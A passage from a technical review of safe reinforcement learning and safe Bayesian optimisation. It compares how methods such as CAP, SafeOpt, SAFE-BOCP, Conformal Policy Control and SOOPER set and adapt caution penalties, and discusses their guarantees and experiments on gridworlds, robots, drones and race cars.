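A policy's true cost can differ from its predicted cost because the model is wrong about where actions lead. Let d(s, a) be the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. One wrong prediction can then add at most B · d(s, a) to the later cost, where B is the highest cost that could still follow. Adding up these errors along the whole path gives

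true cost ≤ predicted cost + γB · E[d(s₀, a₀) + γd(s₁, a₁) + γ²d(s₂, a₂) + …]

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later costs count less. The average E is over paths that the model generates, so the learner can calculate it without touching the real system. The only unknown is d.

If the learner has a u that is at least as large as d everywhere, it can use γBu as the penalty. The inflated cost is then at least the true cost, so every policy that meets the limit with the penalty also meets it in reality, including the policies tried during training and the final one. A safe policy can still exceed the limit once the penalty is added, so the learner may reject many safe policies.

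For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues derive such a u from the number of times n that the learner has tried each action in each state. With S states, A actions, K rounds of training and a permitted failure probability δ,

u = √( (S / 8n) · ln(4KSA / δ) )

Ma and colleagues' test problem shows why this value is impractical. The problem has 64 states, 4 actions and 30 rounds, so with δ = 0.05 the formula gives u = 10.3/√n. The first 500 samples, spread evenly, give about two tries of each action in each state, which makes u about 7. Even after all 15,000 samples, u would still be about 1.3. Since d can't be larger than 1, the learner would have to treat the model as possibly worthless throughout. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty may leave no policy that meets the limit.

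CAP therefore keeps the shape of the formula but replaces its constant with a κ that changes during training, giving κ/√n. The proof no longer applies to this version, so its safety has to be tested by experiment.

### How κ changes

After each round, CAP compares the measured cost J with the limit C:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J − C))

The step size α is a small positive number. The update is the additive feedback rule from the worked example in the first section, applied to the uncertainty penalty instead of the safety weight. Ma and colleagues call it proportional-integral control, after a standard method for keeping a machine at a set point, which adds a term for the current error to a term for the sum of all past errors. The printed formula has only the second term, since κ is its starting value plus α times the total excess so far, apart from the floor at zero.

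The appendix describes an exponential search for the initial κ. The learner starts with a high value, such as 10, and halves it until some policy meets the limit under the current model. The resulting κ is as cautious as the model allows, to within a factor of two, and finding it takes no trials on the real system. The designer also no longer has to guess whether a weight of 10 is strict, as in the earlier example.

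The total penalty κu can fall because low measured costs reduce κ or because new data reduce u. Suppose the limit is 25, the model predicts a cost of 15 for some policy, κ is 40, and u is 1/√n with n = 16. The penalty is 10, so the policy just meets the limit. Over the next four rounds, the measured cost is 15 each time and n grows to 64. With α = 0.5, κ falls by 5 per round to 20, while u falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Both have halved, so the penalty is now 2.5.

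The two can also work against each other. If the measured cost had been 35 in all four rounds, κ would have risen to 60, but the penalty would still have fallen from 10 to 7.5. The learner would have broken the limit four times in a row and ended with a smaller allowance for error. The smaller allowance is reasonable if the new data have corrected the prediction of 15, but otherwise the feedback is too slow.

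### One hundred random gridworlds

The first experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid on which the learner moves up, down, left or right, with a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. Ma and colleagues generated 100 such grids with random rewards and costs and set a cost limit of 0.1. In each of 30 rounds, the learner collected 500 samples, refitted its model and solved for the best policy exactly, which is possible because the grid is so small. The last column shows how many of the policies in a run were infeasible.

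| κ | Final return | Final cost (limit 0.1) | Infeasible policies per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0.0 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Adaptive κ did better than every fixed positive value on both return and safety. With no penalty, return was about the same as CAP's, but a third of the policies were infeasible. The adaptive κ oscillated and fell overall, and its path varied a lot from world to world. Ma and colleagues attribute the weak results of the fixed values to this variation, since one κ can be too low for some worlds and too high for others.

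CAP's record of no violations in 100 worlds may leave out the first round. The appendix mentions that CAP's average return in that round was higher than the optimum, and suggests that the first policies may have violated the constraint. That is hard to reconcile with a count of zero if the first round is included. Separately, the random actions used to collect the first data would normally break the limit, because costs in these worlds average 0.25 per step.

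We also can't tell from the table whether the feedback or the high starting κ prevented the violations. The largest fixed κ was 0.1, while the search for the adaptive version begins around 10. Violations fell steadily as the fixed κ rose, so a higher constant might have prevented them all, with some further loss of return. A run that kept the κ found by the search would have settled this, and so would an adaptive run that started at 0.01.

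### A running robot and a racing car

The two larger experiments come closer to that comparison, although Ma and colleagues don't present them this way. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the cost is the runner's speed, and the limit of 152 is half the speed of an expert trained without a limit. In Car-Racing, the learner sees the track from above as an image and incurs a cost whenever a wheel skids. The limit is 0, so a single skid makes the episode a violation. The runner trained for 100 episodes and the car for 200. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

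| κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes (of 100) | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Fixed at 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| Fixed at 0 | 1588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

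According to the list of settings, κ started at 1.0 for the robot and 0.1 for the car. These values didn't come from the halving search. Both also appear in the table as fixed settings, so the two rows in each pair start from the same κ and differ in whether it could change.

For the robot, adaptation raised the return by 33%, from 1093 to 1456, but led to 1.7 violating episodes. This is good evidence for relaxing a cautious start. However, reward and cost both depend on speed, and the adaptive run and the runs fixed at 1 and 0.1 all earned about 10 units of return per unit of cost. The adaptive learner ran at 95% of the speed limit, while the one fixed at 1 ran at 73%. Feedback let the robot run closer to the speed limit, but nothing suggests that it learned a better way of running.

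In Car-Racing the cost limit is 0. The measured cost can never fall below that, so the rule can raise κ but cannot lower it, and the penalty can shrink only if u falls. The starting κ of 0.1 was also permissive. Holding it fixed led to violations in 149 episodes, three quarters of the total, with a return of 35.4. CAP tightened the penalty from there and ended with 93 violating episodes and a return of 21.7. The paper's hardest task therefore supports the feedback rule but provides no evidence for a cautious start.

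Ma and colleagues write that adaptive κ "incurs much fewer violations" than all the fixed values, but in their table κ = 1 and κ = 10 had fewer violations than adaptive κ in both tasks. Their narrower statement is more accurate. They say that CAP accumulated violations most slowly among the settings where the agent learned to drive at all.

Methods without a model did worse during training. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, needed ten times as many steps as CAP to reach a similar return (1437) on HalfCheetah, and it violated the limit in 108 of its 1,000 episodes. On Car-Racing it learned to stand still. FOCOPS, a newer method, drove as well as CAP after 1,000 episodes but violated the limit in 581 of them. Much of CAP's advantage here comes from needing less data, which would be true of any method that plans with a model, so the comparison with the fixed values is a better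 test of the penalty.

An independent implementation gave less encouraging results. OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe learning algorithms, treats κ as a Lagrange multiplier and updates it from the mean episode cost. Its benchmark page, *Model-based Algorithms*, compares CAP with the same planner without the uncertainty penalty on two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 1. On the task with a simulated car, CAP had a cost of 0.48 and a reward of 23.3, against 1.03 and 27.6 without the penalty. With a simpler point-shaped robot, it had a cost of 0.64 and a reward of 9.5, against 1.87 and 25.0. CAP stayed under the limit on both tasks, but on the second it lost over 60% of the reward, and its results varied widely between runs. SafeLOOP, another method in the benchmark, had a cost of 0.04 and a reward of 22.9 on that task, so staying under the limit doesn't by itself explain CAP's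 low reward.

### What the starting κ can change

None of these experiments varied the starting κ while leaving the adaptation on. The update rule itself gives part of the answer. Each round changes κ by at least α times the excess cost, so over T rounds

average cost − limit ≤ (final κ − starting κ) / (αT)

If κ ends lower than it started, the average measured cost during training was below the limit. If κ starts too low, measured cost must exceed the limit to raise it. With α = 0.01, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 takes a total excess of 90. If κ starts too high by the same amount, measured cost must fall below the limit by the same total to correct it, but this is usually the less serious mistake.

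Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, turn the same kind of rule into a guarantee. Their control variable λ runs the other way, with higher values being more aggressive, and the loss in each step lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that some setting λ_safe brings the average loss down to the target ε within k steps, whatever happens. Then after t steps

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + k) / t

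where λ₁ is the starting value and η the step size. With η = 0.1, k = 1 and a start that is 1 too aggressive, the permitted excess is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. With a start at λ_safe, it is 0.01 and 0.001. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the model, but it does need a safe setting to exist, and it limits the average and not any single step. The effect of the starting value fades as 1/t, so a cautious start matters most in short training runs, such as CAP's 100 episodes.

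The step size, η, also matters. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a square full of recorded pedestrians. With η = 50 the robot hit a pedestrian, but with values from 100 to 1,000 it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner with a fixed, very cautious setting never reached the other side.

These bounds don't carry over directly to CAP's larger experiments, which updated κ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. As long as the excess keeps the same sign, each step is roughly as large as the learning rate, whether the robot's cost is 1 or 100 under the limit. At a learning rate of 0.1, κ can fall from 1 to 0 in about ten episodes, but falling from 10 would take the whole run of 100. Under the plain rule with the same rate, one very slow episode would have brought κ from 10 to 0. With κ fixed at 10, the robot learned nothing useful, so starting that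 high with Adam might have ruined the adaptive version as well.

Ma and colleagues also did not measure whether more caution at the start led to a more accurate model. They warn that too large a κ discourages exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) had already responded to that concern by doing the opposite of starting cautiously, raising its uncertainty penalty during training.

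### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Although CAP can correct a κ that is too small, it can't correct a u that is low where the model is inaccurate. In the gridworld, u comes from counting visits. The robot has too many possible states for that, so Ma and colleagues train five neural networks that each predict the next state with a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u. It includes noise, so it needn't fall as 1/√n. For the car, they use the disagreement between the networks' predictions, which is closer to pure model uncertainty.

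How well such estimates work depends on the setting. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several of them with the true prediction error for a simulated hopping robot, and the variance across the whole set of networks followed the error most closely. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a failure in a newer type of model that predicts how a scene will develop. For action sequences unlike those in the training data, the model's error by step 10 was 2.6 times as high as for familiar ones, but the disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50 the disagreement was lower than for familiar actions. In such a case, CAP would raise κ in response to the high cost, but this would mainly penalise other actions, on which the networks do disagree.

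One way around this is to measure the error instead of estimating it. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, compare each prediction with what the system then does and keep a running average of the difference. Their controller widens its safety margin and increases the penalty for unsafe plans as the average rises, and relaxes both as the predictions improve. In simulations of a moving point and a two-jointed arm, this improved safety margins and success rates over a controller with fixed settings. Unlike CAP's measured cost, the signal responds before any violation occurs. But it measures error in the states the system has just visited, and the proof assumes that the error won't grow over the planning horizon.

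Other recent methods, such as that of Wendl and colleagues, do not use an adaptive κ. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed threshold instead of a penalty. The method trains a safety filter that corrects any action leading to a failure or to a region where the model's uncertainty is above the threshold. As new data enlarge the region below the threshold, the filter intervenes less. On a pole-balancing cart and a walking robot, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures in training than established safe learning methods, with equal or better performance. The filter relaxed only because the model became more certain, which corresponds to u falling while κ stays fixed.

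A fixed penalty still has to be set to the right value. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tried several fixed penalties for a four-legged robot that learned inside a model built from recorded data. At 0.5 or below, the policy scored well in the model by exploiting the model's errors. At 1.0, the policy kept to regions where the model was reliable, and it also worked outside the model. CAP's feedback rule is meant to avoid this trial and error.

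## Safe Bayesian optimisation: how wide a safety margin to keep around each prediction

Safe Bayesian optimisation subtracts β standard deviations from the predicted mean, where β is a coefficient similar to CAP's κ. Theoretical results give how large β must be, but practitioners mostly pick a smaller value by hand, and some newer methods adjust β based on the record of violations.

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money. For example, the setting could be the gains of a drone's flight controller, which determine how strongly it corrects errors. A Gaussian process predicts the result of each untried setting, and the algorithm uses these predictions to choose the next trial. Some settings would crash the drone, so safe Bayesian optimisation also predicts a safety score for each setting and must avoid those that score below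 a threshold.

### Growing outward from a safe seed

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with a seed of one or more settings that the designer knows to be safe. It tries another setting only if

μ − βσ ≥ threshold

where μ is the predicted safety score and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a setting has a μ of 1.0 and a σ of 0.4. At β = 3 the lower bound is −0.2, so SafeOpt excludes the setting. At β = 2 the bound is 0.2, so SafeOpt admits it. If trials of similar settings then cut σ to 0.3 and leave μ unchanged, the bound at β = 3 rises to 0.1, and the setting becomes admissible there too.

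SafeOpt chooses each trial from two kinds of admissible setting. Some might be the best, because the top of their predicted performance range is above the highest lower bound found so far. Others might enlarge the admissible set, because a good safety score there would bring a neighbouring setting over the threshold. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the most uncertain prediction, updates the model and repeats.

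Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, used this method to tune two gains of a real drone that had to move one metre sideways. No trial was allowed to perform much worse than the first controller, which was stable but poor. With β = 2, the algorithm ran 30 trials and never broke this rule. It first tried settings very close to the seed, then spread out to enlarge the admissible set, and finally refined the best region. With a second type of controller, a search without the safety constraint covered a larger area and eventually tried an unsafe setting.

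The seed also limits the final result. SafeOpt can only reach settings connected to the seed by a chain of safe ones. If the best setting lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt may never find it, however much data it collects. Its optimality guarantee therefore covers only the best setting it can reach safely from the seed.

### What the theory requires of β

SafeOpt's safety guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. A common formula for the β that this needs is

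β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and wiggly the function is under the chosen kernel. Since γ grows with the number of trials, the theoretical β slowly rises during learning, so the margin βσ narrows only where σ falls faster than β rises.

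This β can be very large. If the norm is 10, β is above 10, and a setting with a predicted score of 1.0 is admissible only once σ is below 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues say the theoretical value may be "impractically conservative" and suggest using a constant instead. This roughly limits the risk of each trial, but not of the whole run. Under the model's assumptions, a setting on the boundary at β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 drone trials had been on the boundary and independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%.

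Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that published implementations use constants of 2, 3 and 4, all of which void the guarantee. The designer also cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

The effect was measured on 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is the function's value at the chosen setting, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's true maximum is 100%.

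| Margin | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 28.6% that Fiedler and colleagues emphasise is for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is about 4%. The worst case still matters, because a designer has only one function and can't tell in advance whether it is a bad one. The same problem occurs with B = 2.5, where the average is below the permitted 1% but more than an eighth of the runs on one function had a violation.

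The wider margins made the learner safer, unlike the doubled safety weight in SafePILCO's junction task. But with the correct B, almost a third of the runs never started, because the margin around the seed left nothing new to try, and final performance was six points lower than at β = 2. The results give no evidence that the extra caution helped later by producing better data.

### Replacing the norm

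Fiedler and colleagues knew the correct B only because they had built the functions themselves. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers can't derive such a limit from what they usually know about a system, so SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on one can't currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

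LoSBO, the last row of the table, doesn't use the norm. Fiedler and colleagues assume instead that the designer knows how steeply the safety score can change and how large the measurement error can be. If a trial scores 1.0, the error is at most 0.1 and the score changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, then every setting within 0.3 units is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among these settings, so a β that is too small can't cause a violation. LoSBO was safe and performed best, but its steepness limit was the true function's plus 10%. A real designer has to know this limit in advance, because estimating it would take trials, and those must already be safe.

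Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, also use a steepness limit, for a learner that moves through a landscape and must be able to return. Their margin is the sum of a fixed part, which is the limit times the radius over which the learner pools measurements, and a noise part that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The margin therefore narrows with data but never reaches zero. On a map of Martian terrain where slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, their learner had no violations and a mean reward of 0.981, while a method with a Gaussian process and a fixed β had one violation and a mean reward of 0.567. They also report 1,979 certified safe locations against 674, but the first number can't be a simple count because a 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 locations.

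### SAFE-BOCP: letting violations set β

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the goal of zero violations and in return need no assumptions about the safety function. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running total that they call the excess violation rate:

excess ← excess + η(error − allowed rate)

The error is 1 if the last trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. At an allowed rate of 10%, a violation adds 0.9η and a safe round subtracts 0.1η, so nine safe rounds cancel one violation.

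The excess then determines β. An excess of 0 or less gives β = 0, an excess of 0.5 gives 0.67, and 0.95 gives 1.96. At 1 or above, β is infinite and only the seed remains admissible. Because the seed is safe, the excess must then fall, which makes the guarantee possible.

With η = 2, the value in most of the experiments, the rule works almost like a switch. A violation at an excess of 0 raises the excess to 1.8. The learner then has to repeat seed settings for five rounds, until the excess is 0.8 and β is 1.28. Four more safe rounds bring β back to 0, where the learner accepts any setting with a predicted score at or above the threshold, even if its predicted chance of being safe is only about 50%. The rounds at the seed lower β although they reveal little about other settings. A long safe period also pushes the excess below 0, so after 20 safe rounds from an excess of 0, the learner can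 have two violations in a row and still keep β at 0.

The guarantee is that over a number of rounds T, fixed in advance, the share of unsafe trials is at most the user's target α. To make this hold exactly, Zhang and colleagues use a slightly stricter allowed rate inside the update:

allowed rate = (Tα − 1 − (1 − starting excess)/η) / (T − 1)

For 25 rounds, a target of 10% and η = 2, the allowed rate is 4.2% if the excess starts at 0 and 6.0% if it starts at 0.9. A more cautious start, with a higher initial excess, therefore allows a looser rule afterwards. Zhang and colleagues allow any starting excess below 1 but don't report a comparison of different starting values.

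SafeOpt guarantees that there will probably be no violations, provided that B is right. SAFE-BOCP's guarantee holds for any safety function, but with a target of 30%, 15 of 50 trials can be unsafe. This may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for a drone that a single crash would destroy. SAFE-BOCP's guarantee is certain only if the safety measurements are exact. If they are noisy, it holds with a chosen probability, and the learner has to know how large the noise can be and count near misses as violations.

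In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods a kernel that was too smooth for the true function and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate within the 30% target and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by round 20. By round 25, SafeOpt had reached 94.5%, and its violation rate was still above 30%.

SAFE-BOCP's advantage over SafeOpt almost disappears when SafeOpt's assumptions are true. With the right kernel and a large enough B, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 rounds and reached about 83% of the optimum. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed a 10% violation rate, reached 84.5%.

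The other two experiments used problems where the norm is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues set B to 3. The first recommended films to ten users for 100 rounds each and counted a rating below 4 out of 5 as a violation. SafeOpt missed its target of zero violations, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within each of its targets. The second tuned the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reactor. SafeOpt met its target there only when the measurements were very noisy, because the noise widened its margin.

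### Safety compared with a treatment that nobody gave

SAFE-BOCP requires feedback on whether each trial was safe. In medicine, safety often means that a new treatment does no worse than the standard one would have done for the same patient, but nobody observes how that patient would have done on the standard treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates this missing outcome by conformal calibration, which turns any predictor's past errors into a bound on its next error.

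The designer trains a predictor on some of the old data and records its errors on the rest. Suppose there are 99 errors, sorted by size. If the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th. Adding the 95th error to the prediction gives an upper bound that holds with at least 95% probability. This is true even for a poor predictor, but its bound will be higher. If the old data come from a different population, Avery and colleagues reweight the errors, and the bound then depends on the weights being right.

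A trial counts as safe if its outcome is no more than a tolerance ω below this upper bound. SAFE-BOCP uses this result in its update, with a lower target violation rate to allow for cases in which the bound fails. If the user accepts 5% violations and the bound fails 1% of the time, the target becomes (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%. With four such estimates in one constraint, the target drops to about 1%.

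Avery and colleagues tested the method on the same reactor and film data. The standard policy for the reactor was a random temperature between 100 and 120°C and a pH between 0.7 and 0.9. For films, it was one of the five most popular titles, and the learner had to find less popular ones that users would rate nearly as highly. Flagged violations stayed below the permitted rate, and only a few of them were real. A version that knew the true outcomes came closer to the permitted rate, so the estimated bound made the learner more cautious than that rate required. False alarms also affect learning, because the update raises β after a false alarm just as it does after a real violation. With a larger ω, the learner returned to the standard policy less often and found better settings.

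### Conformal Policy Control: how far to depart from a safe policy

The methods so far decide which settings to try. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and a new one optimised for reward, and decide how much of the new behaviour to allow. They limit how many times more likely an action may be than under the safe policy:

controlled probability ∝ min(new probability, cap × safe probability)

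Prinster and colleagues also call their cap β, but a larger value means less caution. Suppose the safe policy chooses a familiar action 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10%, while the new policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time. A cap of 2 leaves weights of 0.2 and 0.2, so the controlled policy chooses each action half the time. A cap of 8 gives the new policy, and a cap of 0.22 gives practically the safe one.

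The learner can set the cap using only records of what happened under the safe policy. If the familiar action is unsafe 1% of the time and the unfamiliar one 30%, the risk is 3.9% under the safe policy, 15.5% at a cap of 2 and 24.2% under the new policy. With a tolerance of 20%, the highest acceptable cap is about 3.8. In practice the learner doesn't know these rates, so it reweights each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the controlled policy is to take that action than the safe policy was. It also adds one imaginary outcome with the worst possible loss, as a margin for limited data. It tries caps from the lowest upwards and stops before the first one that exceeds the tolerance, because a bolder policy further along might look safe by chance.

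The expected loss of the resulting policy is then at most the tolerance plus a term for how much the cap would change if one record were replaced. This bound requires the safe policy to be within the tolerance and new situations to come from the same source as before. Like an ordinary cost limit, the bound holds only on average. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations, which the proof doesn't cover.

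In one experiment, the learner chose which records to use to train a prediction model. The three datasets covered robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. Some records counted as infeasible, and the tolerance for choosing them was 20%. The method kept to this tolerance on all three datasets, and in some cases the model's test error was lower than without control. Unlike the work on SafePILCO and CAP, this experiment measures whether caution leads to a better model. But the constraint was artificial. Infeasible records were those that departed from the main pattern in the data, so avoiding them may have helped only because most test records follow that pattern.

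In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Control at tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences, probably because the learner wasted fewer evaluations. An infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation, so this problem allows tolerances that would be far too high for a drone.

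## Learning that begins from a trusted policy

Conformal Policy Control sets its cap on new behaviour before the learner acts. An algorithm can also limit new behaviour during an episode, based on the cost the learner has already incurred. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), does this with a trusted policy as the fallback.

### The switching rule

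At each step the learner proposes an action a in state s, and carries it out only if

cost so far + Q(s, a) < d

where d is the cost limit. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over. Q is the forecast cost of taking this action now and following the trusted policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[sum over the remaining steps of (predicted cost + λσ)]

Here σ is the model uncertainty at each step and λ is a pessimism coefficient. The penalty has the same form as CAP's, but λ stays fixed throughout training. (The full rule also discounts later costs.)

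Suppose the cost limit is 25, the cost so far is 14, and the model predicts another 6. If λ is 12 and the uncertainties along the predicted path add up to 0.5, the penalty is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The total is then 26, which exceeds the limit, so the trusted policy takes over. Once new data have halved the uncertainty, the penalty is 3 and the total is 23, so the learner may continue. Handovers therefore become rarer as uncertainty falls, even if λ and the limit stay the same.

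The rule works because the trusted policy can take over after any accepted action. If the next proposal fails the test, the trusted policy can finish the episode, and the forecast already includes the cost of doing so.

The learner improves its policy inside the model, where breaking the limit does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the trusted policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the trusted policy would have earned from there. This teaches it to avoid handovers when it can do better on its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where σ is high, so uncertainty encourages exploration during planning, even though it makes a handover more likely on the real system. This addresses a problem with SafePILCO, where a heavy safety weight could discourage the learner from exploring at all.

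### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the system's behaviour changes smoothly, at a rate the designer knows. It also requires a known upper limit on the norm of the dynamics, and engineers can rarely supply this kind of number for SafeOpt. Finally, it assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that the trusted policy is safe under every model the initial knowledge allows.

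The theorem also prescribes the pessimism coefficient:

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / (noise level)

C is usually the highest cost of a single step, γ the discount factor, n the number of state variables and β the width of the model's confidence range. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ is about 5,900. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 would add 5.9 to the forecast for each step, although no real step can cost more than 1, so the trusted policy would be in control almost all the time until the model was extremely accurate. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measure σ by the disagreement between several neural networks and treat λ as a setting to choose, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

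The second theorem concerns regret, the gap in reward between the best safe policy and the policy that actually ran. Over N episodes, total regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the most information the data could have provided about the system. If Γ were constant, running 100 times as many episodes would raise the bound on total regret by a factor of 10, so the bound on average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ also grows with N, and the bound guarantees that average regret approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. This condition holds for very smooth systems but may fail for rougher ones.

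The proof uses a hypothetical case in which the learner already has the best safe policy. The pessimistic forecast would still interrupt this policy and lose some reward, but the loss is at most proportional to the model uncertainty, so it shrinks with data. The best policy must lie strictly inside the limit, though it may be arbitrarily close. Some earlier methods with guarantees first explored without regard to reward and then pursued the task, so their guarantees covered the quality of the final policy but not performance during learning.

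### Simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a Safety Gym robot. They trained the trusted policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. Learning then continued under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and performed at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within it. Every method started from the same trusted policy, so a safe starting point alone doesn't explain the result.

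In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted toward a safety limit, and faster collisions counted more. The trusted policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned on the real car. Across five random seeds, it ended with about twice the trusted policy's reward, and the measured total stayed within the safety limit throughout.

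In a second test on the car, the trusted policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the limit. The two hardware tests show that the approach works on a real machine, but neither included a competing method, so they don't show that it works better than others.

### Whether the caution reduces final performance

SOOPER has two sources of caution, and Wendl and colleagues varied each separately. In one experiment, they trained three trusted policies for the Safety Gym robot, each cautious enough for a different gap between the simulator and the true system. The policies performed differently at the start, but SOOPER reached optimal performance from all three and kept to the safety limit, so a more cautious starting policy did not reduce final performance on this task.

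On a task where a cart swings up a pole, a larger pessimism coefficient λ made safety more reliable but lowered the reward. Wendl and colleagues describe the loss of reward as insignificant, but also as an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration. If σ falls as 1/√n, a learner with twice the λ needs four times as much data to reduce the penalty to the same level. A high λ may therefore only delay learning, but in a training run of fixed length, the delay results in a worse final policy.

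Handovers become rarer both because a more accurate model lets the learner act for longer and because the learner finds behaviour that passes the test. In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues let the simulated episodes continue past the point of handover, so the learner got no signal that its plans would trigger the trusted policy. Its real costs stayed high on both the pole task and a simulated race car. With the signal, both the costs and the number of handovers fell.

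The trusted policy helps as a starting point as well as a fallback. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, so that finding it took more exploration. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, including one that had the trusted policy as its fallback. Another learner started from the trusted policy but fell back on braking, which may be safe but doesn't take the robot anywhere useful. It kept to the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

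### Shortening the guide's part of each episode

SOOPER never sets how often the trusted policy should act. RBGA (Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration), the method of Yu and colleagues for robotic hands, does so with a schedule. At training iteration i, the guide may act for at most

H = 75 × (1 − i/40,000)

steps of a 75-step episode, rounded to a whole number. From iteration 40,000 of 100,000 onwards, the learner acts alone. Before each episode, RBGA also draws the actual number of guided steps at random between 0 and H. The guide is therefore available for half of the average episode at the start and a quarter at iteration 20,000. A stepped version holds H constant for a while, lowers it, and holds it again.

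During the guided steps, RBGA estimates the cost that would follow from the guide's action and from the learner's, assuming the learner acts afterwards. It picks the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the remaining budget and exceeds that of the learner's action by at most a set margin. Otherwise, it picks the learner's action if that fits the budget. If neither fits, it picks the one with the lower estimated cost.

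This check is much weaker than SOOPER's. The estimate is an average prediction with no pessimism added, and after the guided steps, the learner acts regardless of its predicted cost. Yu and colleagues prove that the combined policy exceeds the cost limit by at most as much as the learner alone would, plus an extra term. With their settings, this term is (1 + 2 × the estimation error) × H/2. At the start it is 37.5 even if the estimates are perfect, while the cost limit is 30. The term falls to zero as the guide withdraws, so the theorem limits the harm the guide can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner is safe either.

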